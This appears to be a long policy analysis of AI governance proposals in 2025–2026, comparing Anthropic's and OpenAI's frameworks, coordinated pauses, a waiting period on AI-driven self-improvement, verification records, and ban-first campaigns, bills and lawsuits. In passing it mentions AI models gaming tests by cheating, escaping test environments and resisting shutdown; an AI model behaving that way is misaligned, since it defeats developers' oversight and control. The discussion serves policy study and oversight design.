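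Amodei has since moved closer to the coalition on state laws. In June 2025 he opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" (Quartz, *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*). In the November 2026 essay, he wrote that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability for harm.

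The essay sets out five principles for legislation, including a waiting period before a company uses a new model to improve future ones. Another principle ties the pace of development to progress on safeguards. As InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains, the government could block the training or deployment of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safety and security. This works like an if-then commitment, with an outside authority enforcing the consequence. The power would also cover training, unlike the remedies in the June framework.

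The table sets the proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | Nobody; CAISI evaluates and recommends | None | Displaced where they address the same frontier risks |
| Anthropic's framework, June | A federal agency, possibly only through a court | Missing documents, an inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Displaced only by an equally strong federal law, and only for the functions it covers |
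| Coalition letter, September | Not specified | Not specified; the government sets binding standards | Kept, with federal law as the minimum |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | The Commerce Department, through one federal court | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Displaced on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting |
| Amodei's principles, November | The government | Capabilities beyond set limits without matching safeguards | Free to go further in most areas |

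Amodei's principles are an outline, and Anthropic has previously published proposals stronger than the bill it later took to Congress. Much depends on whether "most areas" includes the power to halt a model, which the October draft appeared designed to take from the states. Campaigners could ask Anthropic to answer that in writing and to say whether it would support letting state attorneys general seek a stop order in federal court.

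## From voluntary delays to a legal speed limit

A power to stop a model deals with one dangerous system at a time. Many safety researchers worry as much about speed, because developers could build a series of models that each pass their tests, but too quickly for anyone to understand them. Campaigners who share this worry can first ask a developer to promise a pause if its rivals pause too, then to delay some of its work unilaterally, then to join a slowdown that outsiders can verify. Finally, they can ask legislators to require a wait before a developer uses one model to build the next. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed work unilaterally, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The companies had not yet agreed on a slowdown that anyone could verify.

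### Promises that depend on rivals

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes an early design for a coordinated pause, in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails stops training it, withholds it and similar models from release, restricts similar models already in use and stops publishing related research. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models. They all resume only after the problem has been analysed, precautions are in place and the work has been shown to meet a safety threshold.

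Alaga and Schuett described four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, developers pause voluntarily, and only public pressure holds them to it. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they share one auditor, who tests all their models and has them all pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett left open where to set the danger threshold, which they considered one of the hardest parts. They also cautioned that competitors who agree to stop work together might break antitrust law, though a third party that passed on warnings about dangerous models could ease some of that concern.

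In this scheme, the developer that finds the danger stops first, whatever its rivals do. Later demands made stopping conditional on rivals. In September 2025, hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind's London office wanted the company to commit to hold back frontier models if the other major developers agreed to do the same. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, in June 2026, also applied only if every rival slowed down, according to the technology blog Tech Trenches, which called it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

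As with an if-then commitment, the promise is easy to make because the developer may never have to keep it. Suppose a developer has five rivals. Four each have an 80% chance of joining a pause, and the fifth has a 10% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that all five join is 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 4%. The least willing company largely determines whether anyone has to pause. Even five willing rivals might never pause, because if each has promised to stop once the others have stopped, they can all continue indefinitely without breaking their promises.

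Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing no matter what the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. A pause therefore needs some way to catch a company that secretly continues.

A made-up example shows how much the speed of detection matters. Counting the danger of a race as a cost, suppose a company gains 8 units a month while everyone pauses, 4 while everyone races, and 10 if it secretly continues while the others pause. Over a twelve-month pause, an honest company gains 96. If the others discover a cheat after k months and start racing again, the cheat gains

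10k + 4(12 − k),

which is more than 96 only when k is greater than 8. A company that expects to hide its work for nine months will cheat. One that expects its rivals to find out after three months would gain only 66, so it does better by keeping its word.

Verification would also let each company see that the others had stopped, so that a promise to pause if rivals do could take effect. Campaigners who ask for such a promise should get the company to name the rivals whose agreement it needs, the date on which they would all stop, and who would check. They should also resist any condition that every developer must agree. A pause among the few companies with the most capable models would achieve most of the benefit, and a small developer's refusal would then not release the others from their promises.

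### What the employees asked for

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it did not ask any company to change its pace. Its signatories argued that society might need more time, that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the tools to slow everyone together did not exist.

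Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after the letter's publication. By one tally, 546 came from Anthropic (9.8% of its staff on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. SpaceX's AI business was absent, which matters for any promise that depends on every rival taking part.

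The letter did not specify what the tools would be, what evidence would justify using them, who would decide, or how much anyone would slow down. Signatories filled these gaps very differently. Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, said the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Jason Wolfe, also at OpenAI, wanted to start with more domestic transparency about training and internal deployment. Their colleague Micah Carroll said the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

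Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because people could sign without agreeing on the danger or on whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected that the phrase "address emerging risks" could refer to models that break out of a test environment or to machines that replace humanity, and that readers would assume the milder meaning. He also doubted that better security and oversight would help once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

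Both are probably right. A more explicit letter would have had fewer senior signatories, and this one required almost nothing of the companies because the signatories were asking the government to act. The letter is useful to campaigners because OpenAI said in its endorsement that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Campaigners can now ask the company what measurement would show that this day had come. Nolan also reports that experts think the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that verify a slowdown and bind every company at once.

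### Delays the companies chose themselves

Companies slowed some of their work before any such system existed. Sam Altman said the July attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training, Axios reported. OpenAI paused again in September, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

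Anthropic says its own delay did not follow an incident. In his November 30 essay, Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and InfoCom says more than 100 others will follow.

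Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Six weeks is about half of a three-month gap. But customers saw no interruption, because Anthropic released new models on September 22 and November 9. The delay affects later products, so its commercial cost will not be visible for some time.

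Anthropic also adopted a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei described the rule as an experiment and said the company may lengthen the wait. He considers even two weeks useful because it prevents a new model from being used to develop its successor as soon as its own training ends.

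A unilateral delay is a bigger concession than a conditional promise because the company gives something up even if nobody follows. It also weakens the argument that a slowdown is impossible. But the company can end the delay at any time, and has more reason to if a rival catches up. Amodei made the same point about his own industry when he wrote that one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk.

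### The five principles

The essay proposes that a law turn such steps into duties for every frontier company. In September, as Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported, Amodei had suggested a speed limit only as a subject for global talks. By November he wanted Congress to consider one without waiting for an international agreement. Stanton and InfoCom describe his five principles:

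1. Risk assessment. A company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally. It also discloses serious incidents, and shares sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.

2. Testing. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, but must follow a defined process so that officials cannot act arbitrarily or in secret.

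3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company gives them roughly the access its employees have.

4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend.

5. Pacing. The government limits how fast capabilities advance across the industry by tying further progress to safeguards.

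Only the fourth principle is new. Amodei says AI cannot yet build its own successor without people, but may be able to soon. He compares the delay to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The delay would give people time to run longer tests, improve protections and stay involved in each round of development.

A law could also resolve the antitrust problem that Alaga and Schuett identified. Companies may break the law by agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not by obeying a delay that the law requires. Amodei acknowledged in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

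An American law would not slow Chinese developers, and President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei answers that export controls can preserve the American lead while companies take more care. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and protect model weights and trade secrets. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, which would allow a longer delay.

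Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep authoritarian states from building advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology and believes that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz points out that the first reason no longer applies if every relevant country joins, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause on that condition. With a clear answer, campaigners would know whether he objects to any pause or only to pausing alone. If he objects to any pause, persuading his rivals to join one will not change his position or bring a pause closer.

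### OpenAI's alternative

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published "People must remain in control of the future". They propose a limit on capability instead of a waiting period. They argue that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, should not become too much smarter than humans, because people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The limit could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each in a series of capability thresholds.

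The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI will publish its progress on this measure. At the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models, because monitoring has become harder as models have improved.

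The published perplexity figures could be useful to outsiders, since a sudden drop would give them something specific to ask about. But the figures will be hard to compare across companies unless they all test on the same text. Perplexity may also not reflect abilities that a model gains after pretraining, when developers reward it for completing tasks. A waiting period avoids some of these problems because an inspector mostly needs to know when training ended and when research with the model began.

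OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, a problem verification would solve. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and asks other frontier developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Until OpenAI adds these, the statement is closer to the July letter than to Amodei's fourth principle.

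### What a wait would do

Anthropic's recent releases give a rough sense of how long 14, 60 and 90 days are. It released models on June 9, July 24, September 1, September 22 and November 9, 2026. The gaps between them were 45, 39, 21 and 48 days, an average of about 38.

Suppose a company finishes a better model every 35 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers can use the newest model for the last 21 days of each cycle. With a 60-day wait, they can never use the newest model, because by the time a model becomes available, its successor is already 25 days old and another will arrive in ten days. The average number of models between the best one they may use and the newest is the wait divided by the cycle length, so a 60-day wait keeps them about 1.7 models behind (60 ÷ 35).

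A wait would matter more if AI could do the whole job of building its successor. If that took only ten days, and only the newest model was good enough to do it, a company with no wait could go through about 36 generations a year. A 60-day wait would stretch each generation to 70 days and leave about five a year.

| Wait | Days in a 35-day cycle when the newest model is unavailable | Average number of models behind | Generations a year if AI needs 10 days to build a successor |
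|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| 14 days | 14 | 0.4 | 15 |
| 60 days | 35 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 90 days | 35 | 2.6 | 4 |

These waits would slow today's development much less than the last column suggests, because people still direct much of the work and can use older models during a wait. METR's November report on Anthropic, as summarised by Tech Trenches, estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. These estimates are good evidence that the feedback loop has started, but they do not show how much of the gain would disappear if researchers had to use last month's model.

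Release dates are also only a rough guide to when training ended, which is when the wait begins. A company may hold a finished model for months. Amodei said Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. If training was complete by February, even a 90-day wait could have expired before release.

The dates also mix different product lines. The Fable models came out on June 9, September 1 and November 9, and the Opus models on July 24 and September 22. The gaps within each line are 84 and 69 days for Fable and 60 days for Opus, an average of 71. If those gaps better reflect real advances, a 60-day wait would leave researchers less than one generation behind. Anyone drafting a law would need companies' internal training dates to choose between these estimates.

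Companies could also find ways to avoid the wait. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might split one large advance into several that are each too small to trigger the wait. It could also use a partly trained version before training officially ends. A law could close these gaps by comparing each model with the best one that has already completed its wait and covering copies saved during training.

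### Whether anyone could check

Tech Trenches makes a strong case against taking Anthropic's delays on trust. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough to proceed. If the original schedule was always likely to slip, the company could describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure.

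One document supports Anthropic's account: the prospectus it filed on October 26, before selling shares to the public. Among the risks to investors, the company listed that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its weights. Because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The filing reveals much less about how firm the earlier date was, and it can't be used to check the 14-day wait that Anthropic announced a month later.

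The exemption for safety work is harder still to check. Suppose a new coding model learns to pass tests by cheating, and Anthropic uses it during the wait to find and fix the flaw in its training. This is safety work, because a model that cheats is harder to trust, but the same fix probably also makes the next model better at coding. Banning safety work during the wait would be perverse, so someone has to judge such cases, and at present Anthropic does. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge them instead, but according to Tech Trenches, the essay does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or logs which jobs used the new model.

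An evaluator would need at least four kinds of records:

- The training schedule as it stood before the delay, with dated approvals, and the computing logs that show when pretraining began.

- A register of models with the date each finished training, and the test results the company used to decide whether it advanced the frontier.

- A log of every research job that used the new model during the wait, who ran it and why.

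- A list of exempt safety projects, written before the wait begins, and a later check on whether their results went into capability research.

The company could keep most of these records confidential. An evaluator would need to publish only whether the dates were accurate, how many exemptions the company claimed and whether any seemed unjustified. Anthropic could give this task to METR's embedded team before the next wait begins. The same records would let regulators enforce a longer wait later. A developer that refuses to keep them for a 14-day wait is unlikely to welcome an inspection of a 90-day wait.

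### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics think Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then at the White House, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company shapes rules to benefit itself at the public's expense. Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti, replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei were not faking their fears. He saw a philosophical disagreement between people who expect gradual progress under human supervision and those who expect AI to start improving itself.

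That reply answers only part of the charge, since a company can sincerely fear a technology and still profit from the rules it proposes. Tech Trenches makes a version of the charge that does not depend on motives. Anthropic had just sold shares in an $81 billion offering and could easily afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a 60-to-90-day wait. A smaller company trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with much less money. The blog also says Anthropic has tended to issue its warnings this year close to a product launch or a financing event, though it says it cannot prove this was planned.

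The objection is stronger against testing and paperwork than against the wait. The fixed cost of tests is a bigger burden for a small company, while a wait most slows a company that relies heavily on its newest models for research. Anthropic, for example, says Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. The rules would also apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so a company several months behind could catch up without waiting. But a challenger that suddenly produced the best model in the world would have to wait before using it to extend its lead, which would benefit the established companies. Legislators could reduce this advantage by paying for smaller developers' tests and by keeping companies out of decisions about who counts as a frontier developer.

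The proposal has found few allies so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Amodei's essay named no bill or sponsor for the speed limit. Others thought he had asked for too little. Representative Greg Casar responded the day the essay came out by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

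## Starting with a ban and accepting less later

Representative Casar answered Amodei's essay by calling for a ban, the strongest demand on the ladder. Campaigners who prefer this order first demand that nobody build superintelligence, and treat audits, delays and thresholds as partial settlements. By December 2026 they had an open statement with more than 100,000 signatures, a bill in Congress and a lawsuit against five developers, but no legislature or court had imposed a ban.

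### What each campaign would stop

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all people at essentially all mental tasks. Its signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. Such different people could agree partly because the statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or how.

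PauseAI wants a treaty that pauses training of the most powerful general-purpose systems, with an international agency to enforce it. ControlAI, a London nonprofit, published a longer plan in 2024. *A Narrow Path* would have countries prevent superintelligence for 20 years and ban AI systems that improve other AI systems or can break out of their environment.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an international agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a tenth of the level at which Anthropic's June framework would begin to apply. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost roughly half a million dollars, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence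 closer, but people could keep using existing models.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development. After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

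The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit in San Francisco want an immediate injunction that would stop five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their own best current model, according to Athrappully (2026) in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* says the order would also prohibit work on AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight.

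| Demand | What would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | Knowledge of how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control |
| ControlAI's plan | Development of superintelligence and some routes to it | At least 20 years, used to build new institutions |
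| MIRI's draft agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Confidence that development can continue without catastrophic risk; no date |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Nothing; it is permanent |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Advanced AI development | A working federal agency with clear rules and a process for reviewing models |
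| California lawsuit | Systems more capable than each company's current best | Proof that the companies can control the technology |

The bill's pause would be by far the easiest of these to end. The new agency could end it within a year by writing weak rules, whereas scientists might take decades to reach a consensus on safety. A developer that could not defeat the bill would therefore try to influence who runs the agency.

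### Wording that a company could evade

The definition of superintelligence changed while Sanders and Casar were preparing the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they released on September 3, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might have argued that some existing models already qualified. The press release for the bill's introduction, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A company could dispute for years that its model meets this definition by pointing to things the model still does badly.

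Both versions also cover AI that is capable of disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government. No developer can safely test for this capability in full, so the agency would have to infer it from weaker evidence. The definition matters more because of the penalties. A person who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

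Casar's own slogan, a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", would be easier to evade than either definition. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta already argues that people will stay in control if individuals direct AI systems towards their own goals, so he could endorse the slogan without changing anything.

The lawsuit compares each company's new models with its old ones, so it doesn't need to define superintelligence. But capability has many dimensions, so a developer could train a model that is much better at biology and slightly worse at coding, and claim that it is no more capable overall. It could also make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools. And because each company would be held to its own current level, the leading company would stay ahead.

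### What the court would have to decide

The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by knowingly building systems they cannot control. They say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harm, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They also cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI acted autonomously.

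Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Athrappully notes that the complaint cites a November 10 filing by Anthropic, made two days before the suit, warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe. Statements like this help show that the companies knew about the risk, but they are weaker evidence that a freeze is the right remedy, because the companies can answer that testing and security would reduce the same risk.

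The plaintiffs have also given different conditions for ending the freeze. UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks halt to new AI model development* says it would last until the companies prove that the technology is under human control. According to Common Dreams, Phil Aroneanu, who runs one of the four plaintiffs, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, also wants it to last until Americans have "a say and a stake" in AI's future. A judge could hear expert evidence about control but has no obvious way to decide when the public has enough of a say.

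In September, Florida asked the judge in its own case against OpenAI to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. A court may find this easier to grant than a freeze, though the motion was still pending in mid-November. If the California court thinks the plaintiffs have a case but considers a freeze excessive, it could order a similar restriction, which would be the kind of partial settlement that ban-first campaigners expect.

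### The argument for asking for the most first

The case for this order has four premises:

1. Safeguards short of a halt do not make the most dangerous systems safe.

2. Small wins let companies claim that the problem is under control.

3. Public attention is scarce, so a campaign may get only one serious attempt.

4. Time is short, so a campaign that starts low may never reach the higher rungs.

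Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, defend the claim about safeguards. According to Common Dreams, they think regulating models case by case is doomed to fail because nobody knows how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose later. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly said that nothing in Amodei's five principles would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically.

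But a regulator does not need to identify every dangerous model if the developer has to prove that its model is safe. When nobody can produce good evidence, the regulator refuses permission and development pauses. Ban advocates can reply that no such rule is on offer. Anthropic's October draft would have made the government prove the danger instead, and a check before release would come too late for a model that escapes during training. The premise is convincing against the laws that companies have proposed, but much weaker against a strict licensing law that also covers training.

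Westover and Sheffield also worry about "safety-washing", in which companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Illinois's audit law is evidence against their argument, but Anthropic's draft, which would have displaced stronger state laws, supports it. Charlie Bullock said in November that the draft was the only federal bill the company had used its influence to support. Small wins seem to do the most damage when they preempt state laws, and campaigners can refuse preemption without demanding a ban.

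Attention to AI has risen mostly after incidents, not because of campaigns, so a group that asks for little this year may get another chance after the next incident. A group that uses a burst of attention to push a bill that can't pass may gain nothing. Ban advocates reply that the public can understand a ban more easily than a dispute over auditors' access. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or at all. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it had an interest in the result, but even its survey found more support, 73%, for the smaller demand of robust regulation of advanced AI.

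A lack of time may also favour smaller demands. New York passed its AI safety law in a single session, while a worldwide ban would need the United States and China to agree and then inspect each other. MIRI's researchers answer that work on a ban must start immediately because it will be slow. Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes them in his newsletter as saying that the technology for a halt "must be developed before it is needed", and that AI chips will become harder to track the longer governments wait. This is a good reason to start tracking chips, but legislators could require a chip registry without first agreeing to a ban.

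Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that losing the fight for a ban does not ruin the chance of winning something smaller. Suppose a ban is worth 100 units to a campaign and has a 2% chance of passing, while an audit law has a 30% chance if the campaign asks for it first. If the audit law is worth 10 units, asking for it first yields 3 on average. Asking for the ban first yields 2 on average, plus the expected value of winning the audit law afterwards, so it does better if the campaign still has more than about a 10% chance of winning the audit law once the ban fails. If the audit law is worth 40 units, that chance has to exceed about 26%, which is close to the original 30%. So the more a campaign thinks audits reduce the danger, the less it can risk annoying legislators by asking for a ban first.

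### Whether a large demand helps a smaller one

Campaigners often say that an extreme demand makes room for a moderate one. They may mean that a person who refuses a large request becomes more willing to grant a smaller one from the same requester, or that a radical group makes a separate, moderate group more popular. Researchers have studied these effects separately, and they occur under different conditions.

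Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues tested large first requests in *Reciprocal Concessions Procedure for Inducing Compliance* (1975). They asked students to volunteer as counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years, and everyone refused. They then asked the same students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the zoo request. The experiment had 72 participants, but a larger German replication in 2021 also found the effect.

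In a follow-up experiment, one person made the larger request and a different person made the zoo request. Only about 10% agreed to the zoo request, compared with about 32% of people who hadn't heard a larger request first. The researchers concluded that people agree to the smaller request in return for a concession, which only the person who made the larger request can offer. If PauseAI asks for a ban and METR then asks for better access, this study gives no reason to expect METR to benefit.

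The result probably applies poorly to companies, whose lawyers negotiate for months and recognise an inflated opening bid. It may apply a little better to legislatures, where the same members bargain face to face and a sponsor who drops a ban and accepts licensing has visibly made a concession. But legislators also answer to voters, donors and party leaders, so the effect is likely to be much smaller than it was among students.

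*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) provides the best field evidence on the effect of radical groups. YouGov surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the radical climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that was not exposed to the protests, so other news could explain part of the rise.

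*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) describes two online experiments, with 2,772 people, on what causes this effect. Radical tactics such as property destruction made a moderate group more popular, but a radical agenda did not. A bill and a lawsuit are conventional ways to pursue a radical agenda, so they may not make moderate groups more popular. A blockade might, though with some harm to the group that carries it out.

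Neither study measured whether a company or legislature conceded anything. The Stanford bargaining experiment from the first section comes closer, and it suggests that a freeze lawsuit could help moderate groups by threatening developers with greater harm. If developers believed a court might stop their work, an audit law could seem minor by comparison, regardless of which group seemed reasonable. The benefit would depend on the suit's chance of success and largely disappear if the judge dismissed it early.

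### Whether audits would prepare for a pause

Supporters of mandatory audits argue that even people who ultimately want a pause should demand audits first. To enforce a pause, a government needs experts who can recognise prohibited work, inspectors with access to it and legal authority to stop it. An audit law would train the experts and give inspectors access. If regulators could also refuse a release, they would have part of the legal authority, and could tighten the standard until no dangerous model passed. Countries could adopt audit laws at different times, whereas a pause has to cover the main competitors together. Developers would also have to spend money on safety research to get their models approved.

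Aroneanu's description of a workable suspension supports much of this. According to UA.News, he told Al Jazeera that a suspension must define which work has to stop, how to verify that it has stopped and what happens to violators. He said this would require government inspections and the power to halt prohibited work, not just limits on public releases. His organisation wants Congress to begin with the freeze, but someone would have to build the inspectorate whether or not Congress starts there.

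But audits would build only part of the capacity needed to enforce a ban. Auditors inspect companies that the government already knows about, while a ban also has to catch people who hide. MIRI's agreement would require chip tracking and limits on research, and auditors would not learn to enforce either by examining a developer's safety tests. Enforcement is also getting harder. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used computers spread across the internet, some with consumer graphics cards, to further train a model with 32 billion parameters. That was far from a frontier training run, but it shows why inspecting large data centres may eventually not be enough.

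Audit firms could also come to oppose a pause, because they would earn fees from auditing new models. Public funding would reduce that conflict of interest. The argument for starting with audits is strongest when the law covers training as well as release, gives inspectors the computing logs and lets a regulator refuse permission. A law that only required an annual report would do much less to prepare for a later pause.

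### Pursuing both orders at once

Some groups have pursued both a freeze and lesser measures. Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI signed the September letter asking Senate leaders for minimum federal standards, which many members of Congress could support. Two months later, they joined the lawsuit seeking a freeze, which Congress was not about to pass. UA.News reports that the plaintiffs also support independent oversight, strict liability for AI products, and states' right to pass tougher rules.

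The companies' lawyers can cite the letter as evidence that the plaintiffs consider lesser safeguards adequate, and legislators may suspect that any compromise will be followed by another lawsuit. The groups could reduce both problems by saying publicly which federal law would lead them to drop the suit. That would also give the companies a reason to support the law.

The Sanders and Casar bill contains smaller demands. A committee could remove the permanent ban and keep the pause, or remove both and keep the agency that approves advanced systems. It could go further and limit the agency to monitoring models and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. Each cut would make the bill easier to pass, but removing the power to refuse approval would weaken it the most, because regulators could monitor a dangerous model but not stop it.

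Sanders himself has not steadily reduced his demands. In March 2026, six months before the ban bill, he introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Moving from a freeze on construction to a ban on a technology looks more like ordinary escalation.

### What ban-first campaigns have won

The campaigns have done best at winning endorsements. The Los Angeles Times reports that employees of leading AI companies backed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz said that on the current path, the most likely outcome was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Their support matters more than the same number of public signatures because the companies depend on people like them.

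By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign. The statement they supported warned about superintelligence but asked the government for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems rather than a ban. ControlAI wants more than this, but it gathered its longest list of supporting politicians by making the smaller request.

The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress where it was introduced. The next visible sign of progress would be a committee hearing, which Democrats can schedule once they control both houses in January 2027. The court had issued no order in the lawsuit by mid-November, and Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* points out that even a successful suit would not shut down existing products.

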